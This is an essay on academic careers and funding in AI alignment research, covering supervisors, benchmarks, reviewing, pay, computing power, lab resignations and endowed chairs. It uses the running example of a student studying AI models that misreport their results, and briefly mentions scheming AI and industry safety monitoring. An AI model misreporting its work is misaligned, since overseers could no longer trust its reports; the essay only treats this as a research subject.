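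All these surveys had low response rates (21% in 2016 and 7.6% in 2024), and people who care about AI's risks may be more likely to reply. Researchers can partly check for this by testing whether the traits that predict a reply also predict the answers. Baobao Zhang and Noemi Dreksler did some of this for a 2019 survey, as a reader of *2022 ai expert survey results* pointed out. Researchers cannot easily check whether a logo or phrase in the invitation attracted certain kinds of people.

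Respondents to the 2016 survey also tended to be less senior. They averaged 2,741 citations and 8.6 years in the field, compared with 4,528 citations and 11.1 years for a sample of those who didn't reply. Hiring and tenure committees are made up of senior people, so a survey of this kind may reflect students' opinions better than those of the people who will judge them.

### From choosing a supervisor to tenure

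Suppose Ruth is starting a PhD in the United States and wants to study how to tell when an AI model is misreporting its results. Her alternative is to study how to train such models faster.

Ruth first needs a supervisor. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* listed thirteen groups led by a named professor. If each takes one or two new students a year, they have about 20 places in total. In any other group, she will probably work on whatever the professor has grants for, and the professor may not know her subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, most of them academics. Among the academics, 63% had never come across the term "scalable oversight" or had only heard of it.

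Supervisors have become easier to find since then, at least for some subjects. Most safety papers now come from outside the safety organisations, so many more than thirteen professors must be supervising safety work. However, that work is mostly on interpretability, alignment training and attacks on models. Ruth's question falls under the other branches of alignment, which include scalable oversight and deception and have produced only about 230 papers at the main conferences since 2019.

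#### Finding a problem with a score

Ruth then needs a problem where she can show progress. Machine-learning researchers rely heavily on benchmarks, shared tests that give every method a comparable score. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, drove progress in computer vision for years because anyone with a new idea could check whether it beat the best published method. If Ruth worked on faster training, she could measure her progress by timing the training runs. To study misreporting, she has to build cases in which she already knows the truth. If people must judge the models' answers, each experiment also takes longer, costs more and may need approval from an ethics board.

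Some safety researchers have tried to supply better-defined problems. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) describes four as ready for research: making systems withstand hazards, identifying hazards, steering systems, and reducing the hazards of deploying them. In 2022 a commenter on the online forum essay *The role of academia in AI Safety* proposed that the alignment community create "the ImageNet Challenge of AI Alignment" and leave academics to solve it. Another replied that anyone who could usefully simplify the problem might already have solved the hardest part.

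Measurable problems are easier to find now. A student who attacks chat models can report how often the attacks work, which may be one reason so many safety papers are about attacks. It is harder to know which measurements matter. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked researchers to rate 105 areas of work on AI reliability and security because there was "considerable uncertainty" about which would reduce risk most for a given amount of effort. Ruth could pick one of these areas, do well on its benchmark and still learn little about misreporting in more capable models.

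#### Reviewers and citations

Her papers then have to satisfy reviewers. A commenter on *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, a forum post by a PhD student in Amsterdam, said that serious AI conferences and journals usually want either a demonstration that something works or a theory that explains a known phenomenon. The commenter could not imagine how a student would publish enough on aligning fully autonomous agents to fill a dissertation. The commenter admitted that this was a cynical opinion with little data behind it, but it describes a real difficulty for Ruth. If she tries five ways to catch a misreporting model and all of them fail, a reviewer may see a paper without a result, even though a frontier lab would want to know about the failures.

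Reviewing is also partly a lottery. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS had two committees independently judge a tenth of the submissions, and each committee rejected 57% of the papers that the other had accepted. A student can protect herself by submitting more often. At the 2025 acceptance rate of 24.5%, and treating each decision as independent, the chance of getting nothing accepted is:

eight submissions: (1 − 0.245)^8 ≈ 11%

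four submissions: (1 − 0.245)^4 ≈ 32%

If alignment projects take Ruth twice as long as projects on faster training, she is about three times as likely to finish with no conference paper, even if reviewers have nothing against her subject.

The growth in accepted safety papers shows that reviewers don't reject them on principle. It doesn't show whether reviewers treat them as favourably as other papers, because the counts leave out rejections. ICLR also publishes its rejected submissions, so someone could find out with little effort whether reviewers are still an obstacle, by classifying all submissions by subject and comparing the acceptance rates.

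Citations probably now work in Ruth's favour. A small field has fewer people to cite her, but it also has fewer papers competing for their citations, so growth matters more than size. Suppose that every paper cites ten papers on its own subject from the year before. The average paper then receives ten citations multiplied by the subject's yearly growth. At the growth rates of 2022 to 2025, that gives:

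safety: 10 × 2.5 = 25 citations

all subjects: 10 × 1.35 = 13.5 citations

Real authors also cite older papers and other subjects, so the true advantage is smaller, and it will disappear if safety stops growing faster than the rest. Citations are also very unequal, which the average doesn't show. Of the papers that twelve large AI conferences published in 2016, the top 1% had received 53% of the citations six years later, and the bottom half had less than 3%. A student who hopes for an enormous success may still do better in a large subject, where more people can use a new method.

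#### Hiring, grants and reputation

To become a professor, Ruth needs far more papers than most PhD students. In 2022 the typical PhD student at a leading American department had led two papers at top conferences by graduation, while those who became professors at top universities usually had led at least eight. Someone who needs eight papers in five or six years can't spend two years on a method that may fail. This discourages slow and risky work on any subject, but it affects alignment more if alignment has fewer problems that can be solved quickly. Companies also offer the same graduates higher pay and more computing power.

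Evidence on hiring will come late because departments recruiting in 2026 are mostly choosing among people who started their PhDs around 2020, when very few conference papers were about safety. Ruth will apply for jobs in about 2031 and come up for tenure in about 2037, so she has to guess what committees will value in those years.

If a department hires her, she will need grants. In 2022 a typical computer-science grant from the US National Science Foundation was worth about $500,000, and a student cost about $100,000 a year, so one grant could support one student for five years. A new professor with three students needs several grants, and has good reason to propose work that a panel will recognise as feasible. Governments do fund safety research. The commenter on the Amsterdam student's post cited the University of York's work on safe autonomous systems and a programme on the same subject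 at DARPA, the US military's research agency. But the commenter expected new money to go to making current systems more reliable, for instance by reducing the risk that a car hits pedestrians, and not to aligning fully autonomous agents.

Ruth may also worry about her reputation. Researchers remember earlier periods when people in their field promised human-level AI and failed to deliver it, and as late as 2022 many still dismissed superintelligence as science fiction. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* was written for these readers. Hendrycks later explained that much of the academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. In the October 2023 survey, 55% of respondents thought that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. A student who heard that view from her professors might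 well leave her own concerns out of a job application.

The risk of seeming eccentric has probably changed more than any other obstacle. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over fears of human extinction and the heads of frontier AI companies called for a slowdown. Two months later, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development. Ruth is unlikely to seem eccentric for worrying about control of advanced AI, but she could still seem unproductive if the worry leads her to questions that take years to answer.

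Tenure would protect Ruth from most of these pressures, but not her students, who would each need papers within five or six years. A tenured professor who cares about her students' careers will therefore keep choosing many of the same kinds of problem.

### Who pays and who gains

A researcher who moves to alignment pays the whole career cost, while the benefit of safer AI goes to everyone. Suppose that 1,000 researchers each have a career worth 10 units in an established subject and 7 in alignment. Each one who switches makes AI a little safer, which is worth 0.01 units to every one of the 1,000. The numbers are invented, and they ignore the benefit to the rest of the world. Ruth's payoff depends on what she does and on what the others do:

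| | Nobody else switches | The other 999 all switch |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth stays in an established subject | 10 | 10 + 9.99 = 19.99 |
| Ruth switches to alignment | 7 + 0.01 = 7.01 | 7 + 10 = 17 |

Whatever the others do, Ruth is 2.99 units better off if she stays. The same is true of everyone else, so all 1,000 stay and get 10 units each, although they would get 17 each if they all switched. Economists call this a public-good problem. It explains how researchers can sincerely say in a survey that society should do more safety research and then work on something else.

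Some people would switch anyway. Ruth's move is worth 9.99 units to the other 999 researchers combined, so it makes sense to her if she values a unit for someone else at more than about 0.3 of a unit for herself:

2.99 ÷ 9.99 ≈ 0.3

This may be why so many early alignment researchers came from the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can. To attract people with more ordinary motives, a funder has to reduce the career disadvantage of 3 units, for example by offering a secure job or funding that doesn't depend on publishing quickly.

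The penalty for choosing alignment also varies between subjects. A student who works on interpretability or on attacks in 2026 has plenty of conference papers to build on and may face no penalty, while a student with Ruth's question may still face most of it. Extra money for alignment in general could therefore go mainly to subjects that researchers would have chosen without it.

### Researchers who disagree with the premise

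The payoff table assumes that Ruth thinks alignment research helps. If she believes the benefit is zero, not 0.01, she has no dilemma, and a grant would only pay her to do work she considers useless. Many researchers seem to believe this, for one of three reasons.

Some researchers think it is too early to work on the problem. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AI able to outdo the best human scientists is too far away to be worth worrying about. Yet 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so some must have agreed with both statements. The objection is weaker now than it was in 2016. Respondents to that year's survey expected AI researchers' own jobs to be automated in 80 to 124 years, depending on the region where they had studied, whereas OpenAI is aiming for 2028. Even if OpenAI misses that date by a decade, someone starting a PhD today would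 only be in mid-career when it happened.

Others think the problem is badly posed. One of Field's respondents wrote that large language models "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives", and 37% agreed that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own. Field suspects that this scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with alignment research than from disagreement with it. Respondents who knew the term "instrumental convergence" (the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as self-preservation) were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated.

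The evidence for this explanation is weak. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in answers, and the causation may run the other way, since people who find a subject unconvincing have little reason to learn its vocabulary. Field also had each respondent read one of four short texts, including a summary of alignment fears by Russell and, for comparison, a magazine article that didn't mention catastrophe. None of the texts changed opinions much. A short text may be too little to change someone's mind, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, but the result suggests that a better explanation alone is unlikely to recruit many academics.

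A third group cares more about harm that AI is already doing. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that researchers should concentrate on risks that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. Researchers' concerns seem to depend a great deal on what they expect AI to become. Among those who thought artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) was inevitable, 5% named alignment or existential risk as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. A researcher who expects AI to remain an ordinary technology and works on biased hiring software has made a considered judgment, and better career prospects in alignment would not be a good reason to abandon it.

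To help separate these people from those who avoid alignment because it could hurt their careers, the survey could also ask, "Would you work on alignment if it did your career no harm?" The answers would still be hypothetical, but a funder could compare them with the number of researchers who apply when a suitable post opens.

### Whether universities suit alignment work

Some alignment researchers don't want many more academics to join them, at least on the usual academic terms. *The role of academia in AI Safety*, however, argued for turning AI safety into a respected academic field. It said that publishing papers forces people to offer concrete solutions to concrete problems, and that universities provide mentors and a way for outsiders to tell knowledge from quackery. The essay also suggested that a lack of concrete problems was keeping out excellent researchers who already thought the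 subject important.

The most forceful reply came from a commenter who thought that universities reward the wrong work. Academics have to publish, so they choose work they can do with current systems and parts of the problem they can solve quickly. They may make steady progress on these parts without ever reaching the core difficulty. The commenter thought that academia might solve alignment in 100 years, but that the world needs a solution in ten.

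Another reply was that the field had not yet agreed on its main questions and methods, and that wanting agreement would not produce it. Some participants argued that progress in such a field comes from a few exceptional people or a small group who talk constantly, and seldom from many people working through a list of simplified problems. The essay's defenders answered that universities can make progress with many people of middling ability, whereas an informal community that grew to the same size might produce mostly nonsense.

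The participants also disagreed about academia's track record. Sceptics pointed out that Chris Olah and collaborators at OpenAI and Anthropic had made much of the progress in working out what individual parts of neural networks do. Defenders replied that academics had developed SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods for explaining a model's individual predictions. By the end, the essay's author and one of its main critics agreed that the best place to do a project depends on the project and the people. A professor with students and a well-defined question should probably stay at a university, while someone without academic credentials who wants to spend three years on an uncertain theory should probably go elsewhere.

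Commenters on the Amsterdam student's post had expected academics to prefer robustness and interpretability, and to do "safety but not alignment". Four years later, the conference papers partly support them. Interpretability and robustness make up much of the published safety work, and both suit short projects with measurable results. But alignment training is also one of the largest subjects, so the prediction was too pessimistic about alignment. The commenter who made it also guessed that perhaps 0.05% of academic safety work would turn out to be critical for aligning very advanced AI. If so, about one of the 2,328 safety papers accepted at the main conferences since 2019 would be critical. If the true share is 1%, there would be about 23, which could easily be more than a small community would produce by itself.

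## Weighing what companies offer against what universities can

Suppose Ruth finishes her PhD on AI models that misreport their results and gets two job offers, one as an assistant professor and one on a frontier lab's safety team. The lab would pay her much more and give her more computing power and access to models that nobody outside the lab can use. The university would let her supervise her own students and publish whatever she found.

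### Pay

American assistant professors of computer science typically earn roughly $120,000 to $160,000 for a nine-month year, and can add up to three months' pay from grants. In 2025 Anthropic advertised alignment research jobs at a little over $300,000, plus shares, which can be worth far more than the salary. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a $1 trillion public company. At that valuation, a 0.001% stake is worth $10 million, or about 70 years of a professor's salary. Early employees gained most from the rise in the share price, since anyone who joins now receives shares at today's price.

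The largest offers go to capabilities researchers. In the summer of 2025, Meta reportedly offered about $250 million over four years to a 24-year-old who had left a PhD programme. Ruth won't get an offer like that for studying misreporting, but some of the people she might have hired will get very large offers.

Most new AI PhDs already go into industry. An earlier edition of Stanford HAI's index put the share in the United States and Canada at about 71% in 2022, with 20% staying in academia. In 2011, industry and academia each took about 41%. A professor who trains 15 PhD students over a career needs only one successor, so most graduates would have to leave academia even if universities matched the labs' pay. These figures therefore don't by themselves show that universities are short of professors. It matters more how often the strongest candidates for professorships turn them down, which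 the figures don't measure.

### Computing power

The median OpenAI researcher uses about $150,000 worth of AI a year, while an American PhD student costs a professor about $100,000. University groups often work with much smaller sums. NYU (2026) announced in July that Microsoft had given its Alignment Research Group an unrestricted $25,000, as part of a programme for outside safety researchers. One person spending at the OpenAI rate would use that up in 42 working days.

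Even so, $25,000 buys some useful experiments. At $2.50 an hour to rent a chip, the gift would pay for 10,000 hours, or three projects of the size Owen and Bye set when they asked AI models to invent a training method. It won't pay for training a large model from scratch. In 2024 Princeton, which is better equipped than most universities, bought 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips for research on language models, while xAI started up a cluster of 100,000.

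But a safety team gets only part of its lab's computing power. When OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023, it promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Jan Leike resigned ten months later and complained that the team had struggled to get enough for crucial research (Gizmodo, 2024). Before Ruth accepts the lab's offer, she should ask how much computing power her team can count on and whether the people building the next product can take it away.

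### Access to unreleased models

Chandar and Frazier point out that researchers at the labs use models months ahead of anything the public can use. Publishing adds to the delay. Suppose a professor starts with a model six months behind the labs' newest, spends a year on experiments and waits five months for a conference's decision. By then the labs have models 23 months newer than the one in the paper. The paper may still be useful if lessons carry over from one generation of models to the next, as Christiano expects, but otherwise it will mainly be of historical interest.

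Academics cannot answer some questions at all. To find out when a model began to misreport its results, Ruth would need copies saved at different stages of its training, and frontier labs seldom release those for their best models. But anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so academics can look inside it and retrain it as they like, which is enough for a good deal of interpretability research.

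### Freedom to publish and criticise

A professor doesn't need a company's permission to publish a paper showing that its model lies. Companies also publish a lot of safety research, but they can withhold any result, and outsiders won't know what is missing.

Communications staff may see even a personal announcement before it is published. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in 2025 to help design the character of its model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) mentions showing the post to communications staff at both organisations before publishing it, but adds that the views are personal.

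However, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, key staff who stayed publicly endorsed the warning that AI companies might be racing towards catastrophe, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Saying in public that the whole industry is reckless is probably easier than publishing an unflattering experiment on your employer's unreleased model.

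Professors who depend on a company's gifts, or on early access to its models, also have a reason to be tactful, because they could lose that support by annoying the company. This is true even when a gift has no restrictions, as with Microsoft's to the NYU group, since the group would presumably like another.

### Who leaves universities, and for what

Chandar and Frazier, who work at Stanford and the University of Texas, have watched friends and colleagues leave both universities for AI companies. They call the result the "Silicon Tower" and warn that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build. A government that wants to regulate a model needs advice from people who understand it and don't work for the company selling it. Even a professor who leaves to work on safety at a lab is no longer an independent adviser.

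For the number of people working on alignment, however, the new job matters a great deal:

| Move | Alignment researchers | Capabilities researchers | PhD places in alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-vision professor joins a lab's capabilities team | No change | Up to one more | No change |
| Alignment professor joins a lab's capabilities team | One fewer | One more | Fewer |
| Alignment professor joins a lab's safety team | No change | No change | Fewer |
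| Capabilities researcher leaves a lab to work on alignment at a nonprofit | One more | One fewer | No change |

Complaints about a "brain drain" usually don't distinguish between people who leave universities for capabilities work and those who leave for alignment work. Universities may lose far more people to capabilities work, because most machine-learning professors don't work on alignment. A funder who wants more alignment researchers should worry less about the total number of departures than about alignment professors who stop teaching.

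The same care is needed with people who leave the labs. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces a resignation note in which Coxon describes three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text, is capabilities work, so Coxon's departure did not shrink Anthropic's safety team.

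### What happened to NYU's Alignment Research Group

New York University's Alignment Research Group may have closed because Anthropic hired its leader, Sam Bowman, who works on safety there. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists the group as closed in 2024, and according to Bowman's homepage, he led it from 2022 to 2024.

But the group seems to have survived. In December 2025 the NYU Alignment Research Group still had a web page describing its work, with no notice of closure. NYU's announcement of the Microsoft gift names three leaders, Bowman, He He and Mengye Ren. That list may be out of date, since MATS's *Sam Bowman* described him in June 2026 as still on leave. Even so, the group was active enough that summer for Microsoft to choose it.

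According to Bowman's university page, his leave began in 2022, the same year he started leading the group, so he ran it for about two years while spending most of his time at Anthropic. Neither of his pages gives a reason for stepping back in 2024, so the Anthropic job may not have been the immediate cause.

NYU did lose places for students, because by June 2024 Bowman was still advising research there but accepting nobody new. If he would otherwise have taken one or two students a year, four years of leave meant four to eight fewer PhD places. A professor on leave also normally keeps the post, so the department may be unable to hire a permanent replacement.

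However, Bowman leads an alignment research group at Anthropic and mentors newcomers through MATS. MATS trainees get months of supervision rather than the years a PhD student gets, but MATS can take people who would never apply for a PhD. NYU's alignment students also still had He and Ren. The case is better evidence that a professor's long absence shrinks a group's intake than that losing one professor to a company destroys it.

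### When a move to a lab's safety team is a loss

An AI company can put an alignment result to use quickly. If a researcher there found a training method that made models report honestly, colleagues could try it on the next frontier model. A professor who found the same method would have to publish it and hope that a company adopted it. The professor would also have to guess whether a method that worked on a small open model would work on a large one.

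A university multiplies her in a different way, through students. Suppose a professor spends half the week on research and supervises six students, and that a share *s* of the students would not have worked on alignment otherwise. Counting a student's year as equal to a professor's, the post adds this much alignment research each year:

0.5 + 6s researcher-years

In a lab job, the same person does research full-time and achieves *m* times as much per hour, thanks to better models and more computing power. The two jobs are equally valuable when:

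m = 0.5 + 6s

If a third of the students came to alignment because of the professor, *m* has to be 2.5 for the lab to match the university. If all of them would have found another alignment supervisor, the lab contributes more even if its models and chips add nothing. The formula overstates the university's contribution by counting beginners as equal to their supervisor, and it leaves out what the students do after they graduate.

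It also leaves out who else would have taken the lab job. If the lab's second choice would have achieved 80% as much, hiring the professor adds only the remaining 20%, and *m* would have to be 12.5. Labs with many good applicants are therefore poor places for a professor who attracts students from other subjects. The argument favors the lab for someone whose project can only be done on unreleased models, or whom the lab could not easily replace. The case for joining a lab is stronger if great alignment researchers are still as hard to find as Aschenbrenner thought in 2023.

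Jobs at a lab are also less secure than at a university, which cannot reassign a tenured professor to something more profitable. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that the departure of nearly half the company's advanced AI safety staff was uncoordinated and came from "people sort of individually giving up". Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company later moved seven people to other teams. The disbanded team's job was to promote OpenAI's mission, so ending it did not cut alignment research, but it shows how easily a company can end a team.

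### The call to leave the labs

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to found deep learning, urged people who put safety first to leave frontier AI companies. He addressed *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He granted that lab staff have far more information and resources than the public, but argued that their safety work isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it can conflict with the goal of releasing the next model. He also admitted that he had once played down the risks so that he could keep doing work he loved.

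Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he runs, which is trying to build AI that won't scheme against people. He said Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. At $500,000 per researcher per year, $200 million would pay for 80 people for five years. That is about a fifth of the 373 safety staff Olson counted at four labs, so LawZero could hire at least some of the people he was addressing. Few universities could hire that many alignment researchers at once.

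Within weeks, the blogger Scott Alexander published *Against SURA*, a widely discussed essay against this kind of advice, though it criticized a movement broader than Bengio's letter. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". According to Alexander, its supporters want employees who worry about alignment to quit, whether they work on capabilities or alignment, and even if their company is more careful than its rivals.

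Alexander would prefer a global pause. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his argument that a pause probably won't happen, and that much of humanity's chance of a good outcome lies in scenarios without one. In those scenarios, it helps if the leading companies are full of people who care about alignment. Resignations on principle would remove such people from the companies that most need them.

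Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, agrees and adds that safety measures are expensive. Decker argues that a company can delay a risky model without falling behind only if it has a lead, so if the leaders stopped now, less careful companies would catch up. Mechanize, an AI company that was hiring engineers, sponsored the post, but Decker says the sponsorship did not influence it.

Mowshowitz concedes that Alexander is right to plan for a world without a pause. But he thinks public resignations do raise the alarm, and that a moderate number of them would probably help even in that world. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a more basic objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He argues that "we are the good guys, so we should build it first" is also the reasoning of people who openly want to dominate everyone else, and that the two plans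 amount to the same thing in practice. Alexander answers that racing was never his first choice. He would prefer a global pause or, failing that, a pause that the most safety-minded companies arranged among themselves. Pace quotes and disputes this answer in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026).

Both sides tend to talk about "employees" without separating alignment researchers from capabilities researchers. If the labs will keep racing whatever anyone does, Alexander's argument is a good reason for alignment researchers to stay. It is a much weaker reason for someone like Coxon, because pretraining research speeds up the race. A capabilities researcher could accept everything Alexander says about the value of safety staff and still conclude that they should change jobs, inside the company or outside it.

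Geoffrey Irving, the former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, proposes in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that a single lab stop its capabilities research and move the staff to alignment and products. The lab could resume training if other companies didn't follow. Moving 500 researchers to alignment would increase the number of people working on technical safety worldwide by half. Many of them would need supervision from people who already know the subject, who are scarce.

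Irving's plan also avoids a difficulty with conditional agreements between labs, in which each company has to judge, usually from ambiguous evidence, whether its rivals are really pausing. A company that pauses alone can define the pause to suit its own teams. But the plan requires a chief executive willing to try it.

Some researchers have taken a position between the labs and their critics. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, which evaluates AI companies' systems from outside. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) describes former colleagues who feel trapped because they may take part in enormous harm if they stay, but less conscientious people will replace them if they leave. Benton doesn't tell them to quit. He thinks that competition makes every frontier company underinvest in safety, and that the public won't support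 limits on AI while it can't see what the companies are doing.

An evaluator like METR needs people who know how the labs work, so some of its best recruits will have worked at one. That counts in favour of spending a few years at a lab, provided the researcher is still willing to leave afterwards. An academic who takes leave to work at a lab and then returns could do similar good by teaching students what current systems are like.

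### New demand from the companies

Competition for these people is about to increase. On 3 December 2026 the White House published commitments by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety and hire an external auditor by 31 December. Each is also supposed to have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by the end of January. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

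Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already have safety teams that they could put forward. The others have further to go. McAleese listed five full-time equivalents at Meta, and Olson counted two or three safety staff at xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. If Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX each built a team of 20, and the auditor of each of the six companies needed 10 specialists, they would want 120 people between them:

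3 × 20 + 6 × 10 = 120

That is nearly as many as the 131 full-time equivalents in all the university groups in McAleese's table. Monitoring and auditing are safety work but mostly not alignment research, so a professor who took one of these jobs might leave alignment without joining a capabilities team. The companies could also meet a four-week deadline by giving existing staff new titles, which would take few people from universities and add few to the field.

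## Creating professorships in alignment

AI companies and auditors can hire alignment researchers only if someone trains them, and much of that training happens in university groups led by professors. A donor can pay a university to create a new professorship in the field. The traditional way is to endow a chair, which means the post is funded wholly or partly by the yearly income from an invested gift.

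### What one more professor adds

Suppose that Ruth takes the university job. If she supervises four PhD students at a time and each takes five years, then over 30 years she trains:

30 × 4 ÷ 5 = 24 PhDs

If one in ten of them goes on to supervise alignment students elsewhere, her post will have produced two more supervisors by the time she retires. That is slow, but it adds the supervisors the field lacks. *The role of academia in AI Safety* accepted that the main bottleneck might be a shortage of experienced researchers who can mentor others. One participant in the discussion expected graduate students to get better mentoring at universities than at nonprofits or on their own, but mostly while working on irrelevant problems. An alignment chair would avoid that drawback if its holder really works on alignment.

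A permanent post also gives alignment standing as an academic subject. Ruth would teach courses, review papers, write references and vote on the department's next hires. A student who worries that alignment looks eccentric on a job application could point to a department that has made a permanent commitment to it.

Geoffrey Hinton's career is the usual example of what a researcher can achieve with a secure post. According to the University of Toronto's *U of T establishes new Hinton Chair in Artificial Intelligence*, he arrived in 1987, developed core ideas about neural networks with several graduate students, and began to get extremely promising results in the 2000s. Many of his students went on to lead AI research in universities and companies. But a professor can't choose what students work on after they graduate. Ilya Sutskever, one of Hinton's students, co-founded OpenAI and spent years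 on capabilities before helping lead its Superalignment team.

### Proposals and existing posts

Detailed proposals for professorships in alignment are hard to find. The idea comes up mainly in online discussions among people who already care about alignment, who sometimes mention it only to argue against it. A commenter on *The role of academia in AI Safety* suspected that a university given money for a chair in the safety of human-level AI would spend it on "whatever their professors would have been doing anyway" and add the relevant terms to its press releases. The commenter preferred to fund a specific project led by a specific professor, which a funder can judge on its merits.

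*How can we secure more research positions* proposed a more ambitious arrangement, in which an outside organisation would choose a researcher and pay the salary. The department could veto the choice, but would otherwise treat the researcher as a regular member without teaching or administrative duties. The proposal was meant to bypass departments' usual hiring, which rarely selects people for their expected contribution to preventing catastrophes.

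Several universities have advertised posts in AI safety, but few of these would suit an alignment researcher. The University of York's *Lecturer in AI Safety* describes a post supported by a gift from the Joan & Irwin Jacobs Foundation. (A British lecturer has roughly the rank of an American assistant professor.) A year later, the university advertised a similar job, *Lecturer in AI Safety* (2026). Ruth might not qualify for it, because the university asked for knowledge of software safety analysis and the hiring group has long worked with companies such as Rolls-Royce and Jaguar Land Rover.

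The University of Warwick's *Assistant Professor* (2025) comes closer, since the job is to lead research on the safety of large language models. But the post is fixed-term, and the models are for ships, aircraft and road vehicles. Johns Hopkins's Whiting School of Engineering listed "Security and Safety of Autonomous Systems" as one of seven themes in a large round of AI hiring. The University of Georgia's *Hiring tenure-track Assistant Professor positions* advertises a job in AI security. None of these titles contains the word "alignment".

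Governments are also setting up centres. Keswani (2026) reports in *Jeannette Wing, executive vice president for research, named co-director of AI safety* that New York State's new centre at Binghamton University will bring together more than 80 researchers. Most of them presumably have jobs already, and the centre's interim co-director is still Columbia University's head of research. A centre like this can lead some of its members to work on safety, but it adds supervisors only if it also creates posts.

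### From the gift to the first students

A chair starts with a gift agreement, in which the donor and the university settle the chair's name, its subject, what its income may pay for and what happens when the holder leaves. The subject is the hardest part to write. "AI safety" would allow the department to hire a specialist in car software, and "alignment" has at least three meanings in machine learning alone. A usable definition might be "technical research on making AI systems reliably do what their developers or users intend, including systems more capable than their supervisors". This defines the subject by its problem instead of a method, because current methods may be obsolete long before the holder retires.

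The department then has to agree that it wants such a person, and the university's senior officers or trustees usually have to approve the chair. Even an internal appointment needs this approval. When the University of Washington chose one of its own professors for a new AI chair, the university's *$10 million gift from Charles and Lisa Simonyi establishes AI@UW* (2025) noted that the Board of Regents still had to approve it.

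Most departments recruit once a year, so a donor who misses the autumn has to wait another year. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Computer Science Faculty Hiring* gives a typical calendar, with applications due on 16 December 2026, online talks in February, interviews in March and a start on 1 September 2027. Oxford also tells candidates that its panels will not simply count papers. If other universities did the same, researchers like Ruth, whose projects take a long time, would have a better chance of being hired.

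After choosing someone, the university negotiates a start-up package, separate from the endowment, to pay for students and equipment until the new professor wins grants. On its fundraising page *Computing and AI*, the University of Chicago asks donors to fund start-up packages, computing and student fellowships as well as professorships.

For a gift signed in January 2027, a smooth run would look roughly like this:

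| Step | When |
|---|---|
| Donor, department and university agree on the terms and the subject | January to June 2027 |
| University approves the chair and advertises it | By September 2027 |
| Applications, talks and interviews | December 2027 to March 2028 |
| Offer and negotiation of the start-up package | Spring 2028 |
| Professor starts | September 2028 |
| First students start | September 2028 or 2029 |
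| First students finish their PhDs | 2033 to 2035 |

The 20 months from gift to start are in line with recent cases. Harvey Mudd College announced an AI chair in March 2026 (*Harvey Mudd Establishes New Endowed Professorship*, 2026) that starts in July 2027, more than 15 months later (*Segal Endowed Professorship in AI*, 2026). Tufts University is taking longer. In February 2026 it was already searching for an endowed professor to direct its Institute for Artificial Intelligence (*A gift to the Tufts Institute for Artificial Intelligence funds university-wide discovery*, 2026). It is still inviting applications for a start in September 2027 (*Employment opportunities*), at least 18 months after the search began.

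A search can also fail through no fault of the donor or the candidates. The University of Chicago reported that many leading computer-science departments froze hiring or changed their priorities partway through the 2024–25 season. A failed search usually delays the appointment by a year.

A new professor's first PhD students may come a year after she does, because American departments choose most of them in the winter, before she has signed a contract. Ruth could start advising sooner if students already in the department wanted to work with her. Harvey Mudd's chair will train no PhDs, because the college teaches undergraduates. Its subject is still promising, since students will test AI systems for robustness and reliability.

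### What an endowment pays for

The Allen School's *Endowments for Faculty Excellence* sets out the arithmetic for computer science at the University of Washington. An endowed professorship there takes $1 million and an endowed chair $3 million. The school can spend roughly 4% a year, and it reinvests any further gains to keep up with inflation:

professorship: $1,000,000 × 0.04 = $40,000 a year

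chair: $3,000,000 × 0.04 = $120,000 a year

A PhD student costs about $100,000 a year, so the income from the professorship would cover less than half a student, and the income from the chair a little more than one. Neither creates a new job. The school pays the salaries of its best people in other ways, and describes this income as discretionary money that helps it recruit and keep them.

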